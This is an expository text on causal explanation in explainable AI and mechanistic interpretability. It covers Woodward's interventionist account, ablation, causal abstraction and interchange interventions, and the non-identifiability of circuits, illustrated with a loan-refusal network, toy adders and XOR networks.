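The best-known account of this kind comes from the philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that an explanation must answer the question of what would have happened if things had been different. On his account, a model M causally explains why Y had the value y, by citing the fact that X had the value x, if it meets three conditions:

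1. M's generalisations are at least approximately accurate, and X and Y really did have the values x and y.
2. According to M, Y would be y under an intervention that set X to x.
3. Some possible intervention would set X to another value x′, and M correctly gives the different value y′ that Y would then have.

The barometer reading fails the last condition as an explanation of the storm, because forcing the needle up does not prevent it. The explanation "the network refused because the accounts were eleven months old" meets the condition if the network would approve the same application with fourteen-month-old accounts and M correctly predicts that approval.

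The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Suppose storms follow 70% of days when a barometer's needle is low, but only 20% of all days. Then P(storm | low needle) is 0.7. If someone sets the needle by hand on randomly chosen days, its position no longer depends on air pressure and carries no information about the weather, so P(storm | do(low needle)) is 0.2. A surrogate fitted to past applications estimates probabilities given what is observed, but Woodward's conditions concern probabilities after an intervention.

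The conditions are also fairly weak. One correct contrast, between eleven months and fourteen, is enough to satisfy them, even if nobody knows how the network gets from the age of the accounts to the refusal.

### Effects on the output and effects in the world

Almost every question people ask of XAI has the form "why did the model give this output rather than that one for this input?" The answers from LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are causal claims, whether or not the methods' designers saw them that way, so it is fair to hold them to Woodward's conditions.

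Causal claims are usually hard to establish, but less so for a trained model. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, and an unmeasured factor may explain any correlation. These obstacles mostly disappear with a model that stays fixed during the inquiry, involves no randomness and is easy to query. The bank can submit an application, change one number, resubmit it and compare the results.

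Such an experiment only tests the model, though, and a cause of the model's output need not cause anything in the world. The higher credit limit, for example, would get the loan approved without making repayment more likely.

An edited record may also describe something that can't exist. Some methods measure the importance of an input by shuffling its values among the records. If a medical model receives both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such records, and if the model predicts badly on them, pregnancy will get a high importance score even when it has nothing to do with the disease.

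Distinguishing the model from the world also clears up much of the dispute over how SHAP should treat correlated inputs. Treating the inputs as independent suits someone checking whether a model discriminates by race, because the question is what the model does with its inputs. Someone looking for a biological marker must account for how the inputs vary together in real patients. That person also needs a causal model of the disease, because correlations alone don't establish causes.

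### The network as a system of causes

Experiments on inputs leave open how a network reaches its answers, so researchers also intervene on the inside. A neural network lends itself to this because it already has the form of a causal model. Its variables are the activations, its equations are the weighted sums, and causes run from earlier layers to later ones:

h₁ = f₀(x), h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on up to the output.

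Here x is the input, h₁ is the list of activations in the first layer, and each f is one layer's calculation. An intervention, written h ← c, overwrites chosen activations with the values c, then runs the later layers as usual.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that uses such interventions to work out which algorithms networks have learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell but still has to work out what the reactions accomplish together.

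In much of the work, researchers look for *circuits*, parts of a network's computation that they propose are responsible for one behaviour. One well-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It concerns sentences about one person giving something to another, which the model has to finish with the right name.

The simplest test of a circuit is *ablation*. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the network again. If the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated and survives when everything else is ablated, the circuit is a good candidate for the cause. Suppose the bank ablates one unit while the network processes the refused application, and the estimated risk falls from 50% to 31%. This shows that the unit's activity affected the refusal, which correlations alone could not establish.

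Ablation doesn't show what the unit's activity represents, though, which might be the age of the accounts, their number, or both. Zero may also be a value the unit never takes in normal use, so the network would be operating outside its usual conditions, like the medical model when given pregnant men as input. Another component may also compensate for the ablated unit, making the unit appear to have no effect when it normally does.

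Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for more before they will say that a pattern of activations *represents* a property. They take three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In the case of young accounts, they come to this:

- **Information:** someone can train a small program to read off from the activations whether the accounts are young.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
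- **Misrepresentation:** copying in activations from an applicant with young accounts makes the network treat an applicant with old accounts as if they were young.

Ablation bears on use. The copying test is more demanding, because the researcher has to say in advance which mistake the network will make.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* turns this copying test into a general method for checking whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the definition that most later work builds on. The algorithm is itself a small causal model with a few named variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets it out, an *alignment* divides the network's variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a block of leftovers. It also supplies a map that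 turns the activations in each block into a value of the corresponding variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

- intervene on a block in the network, let the network run, then translate its state into the algorithm's variables
- translate the intervention first, make it in the algorithm, and let the algorithm run

A researcher might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers a, b and c first computes S = a + b and then S + c. On the input (1, 2, 3), S would be 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S would be 9 and the output is 15. To test the hypothesis with an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations of the block that supposedly holds S. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrites that block with the saved activations before the calculation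 continues. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds S = 9 from the first run to c = 3 from the second, and it should output 12 instead of the 6 or 15 it gives on ordinary runs.

A result of 12 is also consistent with the hypothesis that the network computes b + c first and then adds a. The block would then hold 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. The two hypotheses predict the same output because each number differs by the same amount between the two inputs, so swapping any two of them has the same effect. They predict different outputs if the second input is (4, 6, 9) instead.

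| What the copied block holds | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Both algorithms give the right sum for every input, so a fidelity score based on outputs could never choose between them.

Researchers run many such trials and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of trials in which the network's output equals the one the algorithm predicts:

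IIA = (number of trials with a matching output) / (number of trials)

If 930 out of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, the IIA is 93%. This score should be compared with a baseline, since guessing on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers gives about 50%.

Networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron. Suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c. On (1, 2, 3) their activations are 6 and 0, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. Copying either neuron's activation moves a mixture of S and c. But half the sum of the two activations is S, and half their difference is c. The researcher can therefore convert the activations to S and c, replace S = 3 with S = 9, keep c = 3, and convert back, which gives activations of 12 and 6. If the network reads its answer from the first neuron, the output is 12, as predicted.

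In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual solution, *distributed alignment search*. A reversible function φ, the *alignment map*, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher decides which coordinates represent each variable. A program then adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Like LIME's linear model, the resulting φ is chosen because it has the lowest error in its class, but it has to fit the results of interventions.

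The table also doesn't distinguish a block that holds a and b separately from one that holds their sum. Both give the same outputs, since swapping both numbers swaps the sum too. The map from the block to S can do the addition itself, so a perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has added a and b by that point.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

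A *model-level* explanation covers the network, not the whole product around it. A chatbot, for example, combines a language model with a procedure for picking words and perhaps with search tools or other models. In the case of the refused applicant, an explanation of the network leaves out the cutoff that the bank chose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the field, one that matters more as developers build systems from many interacting models.

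*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation puts causes and effects in the right order, but the aether does not exist. The requirement conflicts with Fleisher's defence of surrogates, which relied on useful falsehoods such as the assumption that gas molecules never attract one another.

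*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a true answer to why a heated rod got longer, but it only cites a law. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more when the metal is hot and so sit further apart on average. A correlation, such as ice cream selling well on days with shark attacks, also provides no mechanism, and neither does explaining the heart by its purpose. "The accounts were eleven months old" can therefore meet Woodward's criterion without being mechanistic.

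Karl Popper called a claim *falsifiable* if some possible result would refute it. The hypothesis that a block holds a + b is falsifiable if the researcher names the block and the map before the trial, because an output of 16 where the hypothesis predicts 13 would then count against it.

This definition assumes that the network contains something to find, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. A network that does well on unseen cases must have learned regularities from its training data and stored them in some form. Its internal computations produce its outputs, so the network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*. A proposed explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at every layer. They contrast this with *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only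 the same outputs. The two ways of adding three numbers are equally faithful behaviourally, but at most one can describe the order in which a given network adds.

Every network almost certainly has a causal explanation of some kind, since the full list of its calculations is one. It is much less certain that every network has an explanation short and familiar enough for people to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important in such systems, but they offer it as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true.

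Their definition of faithfulness also depends on what "match" means. The algorithm's S is a single number, while a layer may have hundreds of activations. Checking whether a value of S such as 9 matches those activations requires choosing a map from one to the other, so the definition is only as strict as the rules for choosing maps.

### Why an unrestricted map proves too much

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The result covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. It rests on five assumptions:

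1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
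5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The assumptions are fairly plausible. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, language models built as transformers, the usual design, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. They concede that the second and third assumptions can fail in some networks.

The adding network illustrates the proof. Because every input produces different activations, there is a map φ under which each new coordinate alone identifies the entire input. The coordinate labelled "S" then determines a + b, because it determines a, b and c. After the swap, the S coordinate identifies (4, 5, 6) and the remaining coordinates identify (1, 2, 3). The network never produces this combination by itself, so φ can be defined to convert it back into any unused activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to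 the output 12, and φ is defined to use those. The same construction works for b + c, or even for an implausible algorithm, because all the arithmetic that the trial was meant to detect takes place in the map.

A map like this is an enormous lookup table, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn one from data. Sutter and colleagues address that question with experiments comparing three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one that rotates or reflects the coordinates, and a non-linear one that is a reversible neural network.

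The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithms the experimenters knew. The networks received six short lists of numbers and had to compute (p and q) or (q and r), where p, q and r each state that two of the lists are equal. A network can follow this formula as written or compute q and (p or r), which always gives the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in its second layer, and another to hold those of the other formula. In that layer, the two simpler maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect IIA, while the wrong one reached only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the non-linear map, the wrong algorithm scored almost as well as the right one. The linear map's success is less impressive given that the training had deliberately put the values where a simple map would find them.

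In a second task, a network had to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄) were both true or both false, where each x is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that checks the two equalities separately dropped in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network was no longer using the results of those checks by then. But the drop disappeared with non-linear maps, and the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

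The one clear failure came on the same task, where an algorithm that only copies x₁ and does everything else in a single step stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map to only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it reached at most 55%, even on its training data. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but that map was probably too complex for the network they used to represent it.

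They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints from different stages of training, on completing a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The small models had a lower IIA after full training than before it.

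These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. In a run without a swap, applying φ to the activations and then inverting it changes nothing, so the network still makes its mistakes and the algorithm can't be a true abstraction of it. But an IIA calculated only from runs with swaps doesn't count those mistakes, and in those runs the map can make the network output the right name.

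### What remains of causal abstraction

The score became somewhat more informative when Sutter and colleagues made the test harder. In the main experiment, they fitted the map on one set of sentences and tested it on another, but the two sets could share names. When the test sentences contained only new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached a perfect score and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the maps for the random model had learned something about particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something more general. An IIA is therefore much better evidence if it stays high on new kinds of input and the same procedure fails on a *null model*, such as a network with random weights.

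The other remedy is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, and most researchers already use those. With the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition into a proper argument. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the linear map too may have been performing part of the task.

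Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store information linearly, which could be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way. The absence of such cases is some evidence for the assumption, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers looked for variables with non-linear maps as often as with linear ones. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a linear map may miss what the network does, while an unrestricted one lets researchers find whatever they propose.

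Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, "this network computes a + b first" is not falsifiable if the researcher may choose any map after seeing the results. It becomes falsifiable once the researcher commits to a class of maps, but the result then holds only for that class. If the hypothesis fails the test, either the network doesn't compute a + b or it stores the sum in a form that the permitted maps can't read.

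So even with interventions, researchers must still judge what counts as a simple explanation. Interventions rule out many hypotheses that fit the outputs perfectly, as the adding network showed, provided the map is too simple to perform the network's computation itself. Even a strict limit on maps may leave more than one answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, and notes that several alignments may still connect the same network to the same algorithm.

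## When many explanations fit equally well

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the observations single out one value for it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that the number of people infected in an epidemic is not identifiable from case counts alone, because the count also depends on what share of infections doctors detect. A thousand recorded cases could mean 10,000 infections with a 10% detection rate or 2,000 with a 50% rate, and counting the cases more accurately would not rule out either.

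*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. It defines explanations as *identifiable* if only one of them meets a fixed set of standards. Explanations that answer different questions or use different levels of detail can all be true together, so they aren't rivals. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

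*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability in terms of the chosen queries, allowed explanations and error measure. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only allowed one with the lowest expected error, not counting explanations that differ from it only in ways everyone has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on what people ask about the network as well as on the network itself.

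### Two reasons for a tie

Several explanations can fit equally well because the evidence is too limited to distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *underspecification*. For example, the bank's rule about debt and late payments could match most decisions of a network that uses only account age. Underspecification mainly affects methods that fit or predict observations.

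They can also tie because the network really does contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. This is *overdetermination*, and it mainly affects causal methods such as ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case, which fits the bank easily. Let X be 1 if an applicant's accounts are young and 0 if they are not. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the network refuses the loan (Y = 1) if either unit is on:

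A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the outputs stay the same. The circuit {A} passes, because Y then equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, and so does {A, B}. Only the empty circuit fails, because it approves everyone.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that covers everything the network does, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats the two units alike can break the tie. Ablating A alone changes nothing, because B still produces the refusal.

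### Every explanation of a very small network

An invented example can't show how often trained networks behave like this. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

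The circuit-first search tested every possible sub-network alone on the XOR data and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each circuit, it then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the unit's activations. It found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The algorithm-first search started with two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for units that could hold the intermediate results. The score for each match was its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps whose result the algorithm predicts. The search found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

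The full list of readings for one circuit in another XOR network of the same size shows where such numbers come from. One unit's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Reading the unit as a logic gate requires a cutoff between "on" and "off". With a low cutoff, the unit detects "not both", and with a high cutoff, it detects "neither". Each reading leads to complete explanations of XOR that fit perfectly.

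Some of the other alternatives are less serious because they are near-duplicates. Suppose the first two units stand for "not both" and "neither". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so the second unit is never on without the first. A later unit could then mean "at least one of these is on" or "the first is on", and no actual input would tell these apart. In the same network, two of the four formulas that passed the algorithm-first search differ only in swapping "true" and "false" throughout. The totals therefore overstate how many distinct explanations there are. Even without such duplicates, more than one explanation would remain, because two different units could each hold the result "at least one input is 1".

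Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the program skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network.

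Changes to training had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

The same study also tested a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. This network was too big to search completely, so the study searched only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

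### From toy networks to language models

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has to get only four answers right, while a language model faces far more demanding tests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

Later work suggests that the problem of multiple explanations persists, though it may be milder. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits remain non-unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the explanation of a language model's answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

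*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a condition under which different circuits must fit equally well. Suppose two sets of connections overlap very little but contribute almost equally to the output on every input, differing by less than half the margin by which the right answer wins. Each set then forms a circuit that keeps the model's full accuracy. The proof approximates the model's computation as a sum of linear contributions. It also assumes the redundancy instead of deriving it, so it doesn't show how often real models meet the condition.

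The Pythia results permit a more optimistic reading, which gives *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* its title. The circuits contained different components but were functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, researchers may be able to trust a claim about what a model computes even if they doubt any claim about exactly where it computes it. But *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations that proposed contradictory mechanisms.

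### How much circuits change with the data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use programs to estimate one. For each connection, a typical program replaces the signal with its value from an altered input and records how much the output changes, or approximates that change with a faster calculation. It then averages these effects over a dataset and keeps the connections with the largest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the dataset and the settings. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

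They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Overlap between two circuits ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Redrawing the dataset 100 times at random from the same examples produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. The average was about 0.8 with newly generated examples or paraphrased prompts.

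Some of this instability comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied so much between inputs that its standard deviation was often close to half its mean. The faster approximations that researchers normally use varied even more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings could matter even more. On a task where Llama had to name a year later than a given one, two reasonable settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Their answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, yet the circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). A researcher who ran only one of these analyses would not have learned from it that a very different circuit fit about as well.

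Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data, from the variation they measured, some of which might shrink with larger samples or better approximations. They tentatively suggest, as a minimum, calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. The average of 0.561 is well below that threshold.

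*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used a less demanding test of whether different defensible analyses agree on which band of layers matters most. With circuit size held fixed, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for randomly chosen circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits do contain some information about location. The comparison initially gave the opposite result because very large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always agree with each other.

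### The best of a bad lot

Stability isn't enough either, because a method can produce roughly the same bad explanation each time. On the verb task, the program found circuits that overlapped fairly well for one of the Llama models under seven different settings, with Jaccard indices between 0.53 and 1 relative to the most central circuit. But these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 73% to 76% of inputs.

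A search for the best-fitting explanation always returns something, even when every candidate is poor, which Bas van Fraassen warned about as "the best of a bad lot." The residual risk, the lowest error that any allowed explanation achieves, measures how poorly the best candidate fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting it with every explanation. Residual risk is separate from identifiability, because a single explanation can fit clearly better than the others and still be poor, and thousands can fit equally well with no errors at all.

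Researchers usually can't calculate the residual risk exactly. The error of the circuit they found is only an upper limit on it, because the program may have missed a better circuit. A low residual risk answers only part of van Fraassen's worry, because the true explanation may be missing from the candidates. If the bank's researchers consider only circuits with one unit, {A} and {B} each have zero error but leave out half of what happens.

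### Explanations of random networks

Even a score well above chance may reveal nothing about what a network has learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a huge number of regions without correcting for those that would pass by luck.

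The equivalent test for AI is to run a complete explanation method on a null model, one known to lack the mechanism in question, and see whether the method still returns an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights to random values. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several features of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A *probe*, a small program trained to predict a property from the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

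At that threshold, a hundred independent tests on pure noise give about five positive results, but standard corrections for multiple testing easily remove these correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it isn't due to chance. Random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe can predict the answer from words such as "wonderful".

A fairer test compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Run the same method on B random networks and calculate

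p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. On this test, probes for sentiment on trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on random BERTs at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may well contain grammatical information, but much of it was already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input, so a probe can't show that those layers computed it.

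A finding can pass this test. In a small Pythia model, probes could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from the tokens of their names, even before the first layer. To isolate what the layers added, the null models kept the trained input representations and randomised only the layers after them. The random layers made the location harder to recover, while the trained layers made it slightly easier, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant.

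Choosing the wrong null model can make the test worthless. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that take positions and times as inputs and are trained to solve physics equations. A common check is to shuffle a concept's values across those inputs and see whether the correlation disappears. But shuffling destroys the concept's smoothness, and any network that computes smooth functions will match a smooth concept better than a scrambled one, so every concept passed. *PhysSAE* instead required a trained network to beat the 95th percentile of a group of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

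Null models don't resolve ties between explanations. The circuits {A} and {B} would both do better than circuits from a random network, because both carry the information about young accounts. A null model rules out explanations that the method would also have produced from a random network, but several incompatible explanations may remain.

### Richer questions and narrower answers

Overdetermined outputs require more tests. In the two-unit example, a researcher could force A to 1 for an applicant with old accounts. The network would output a refusal, because one active unit is enough. The circuit {B} ignores A, so it wrongly predicts an approval. Forcing B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

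Additional questions can only remove explanations from the set that answers everything correctly, so asking fewer questions can't produce a unique explanation. But even with interchange interventions as the questions, two algorithms had perfect mappings to the XOR network, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues showed that any algorithm can pass if the maps are flexible enough. In a large network, researchers also don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding those interventions as an open problem.

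Underspecification calls for restricting which explanations are allowed. Limiting a probe's complexity, for instance, helps prevent it from computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. But a restriction can produce a unique answer without any evidence for it, as may happen when the bank's data scientist allows only rules about debt and late payments. Mukundan and colleagues write that a prior preference may select a model "without identifying it from the observations".

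Researchers often make such restrictions without mentioning them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, lists several behind overwriting activations. One is that the chosen components include every causal pathway, and another is that the overwriting doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant. The first assumption fails for the two-unit network if the researcher examines only A.

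When neither remedy works, researchers can report all the explanations that remain. For the outputs of the two-unit network, they would report that either pathway suffices. A Bayesian version gives each explanation a probability, and the probability stays spread across those the evidence can't separate. A list of 45,543 explanations is too long to read, so reporting them all is practical only if researchers can group the ones that differ in name alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes the related, more modest goal of finding out whether different methods arrive at equivalent features, which is easier than finding out whether any of them has found the true ones.

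### Explanatory virtues

Researchers could also break ties by loveliness, the qualities such as simplicity and precision that Peter Lipton thought scientists go by. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such criteria into an "Explanatory Virtues Framework" for mechanistic interpretability. They draw on four traditions, two of them named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch:

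| Tradition | What counts in favour of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It was plausible beforehand, makes the observed data probable, makes narrow predictions and ties observations together |
| Kuhnian | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope and simple, and it succeeds on new data |
| Deutschian | It is falsifiable and hard to vary |
| Nomological | It appeals to general laws, here laws about neural networks |

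They give most of these a formula. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability of the observed data x if explanation E is true. *Co-explanation* measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two refusals a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as unrelated, their joint probability is 0.25 and its co-explanation is log 1, or zero. If it traces both to one cause, so that they always occur together, the joint probability is 0.5 and its co-explanation is log 2.

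Deutsch's idea is that a good explanation can't easily be adjusted to accommodate whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call E hard to vary if no small edit would improve the score

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of complexity. This has the same form as LIME's objective, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, so it can produce the same ties. The circuits {A} and {B} fit equally well and are equally complex. Because the definition compares E only with its close neighbours, very different explanations may all be hard to vary.

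In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation of their networks. They also doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Training doesn't necessarily give a network the simplest mechanism for its task, and in the two-unit network the smallest circuits are incomplete.

"Simple" is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. For example, *sparse autoencoders* describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features, and researchers usually prefer descriptions with fewer active features. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, preferring shorter descriptions instead made the feature-based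 explanation unique. The virtues did single out one explanation in this case, but the result depends on the measure of simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question.

They think work on circuits produces falsifiable explanations but does poorly at connecting phenomena and finding general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They are more hopeful about *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy.

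The two-unit network shows why this is promising. A proof that relies only on A can guarantee a refusal for every applicant with young accounts, but it can't guarantee an approval for anyone else, since B might be on. A proof that the network always follows X has to mention both units. An explanation that leaves out a redundant pathway therefore does worse when judged by proofs about the whole network, but not when judged by the ordinary circuit test. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative proofs for much larger models.

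### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Boge and Mosig want researchers to choose among explanations by finding a new observation that one explanation predicts and its rivals exclude, rather than by inspecting the explanations' virtues. They warn that without such tests, explanations of AI may become "just so stories", a charge critics made against biologists who could invent an evolutionary purpose for any trait.

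They use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis H, new evidence E and background knowledge B, it is

power = [ P(H | E, B) − P(H | not-E, B) ] / [ P(H | E, B) + P(H | not-E, B) ]

Explanatory power ranges from −1 to 1. If observing E would raise the probability of hypothesis H to 0.9, and not observing E would lower that probability to 0.1, then H's power to explain E is 0.8. A decisive test needs two incompatible hypotheses that both explain what people already know, and a new observation. One hypothesis must have a power near 1 to explain the observation, and the other must have equally high power to explain its absence.

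When the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water, either a vital force in the pollen or the motion of water molecules could have explained it. He then tried particles of lifeless material. They jiggled too, which only the molecular explanation predicts.

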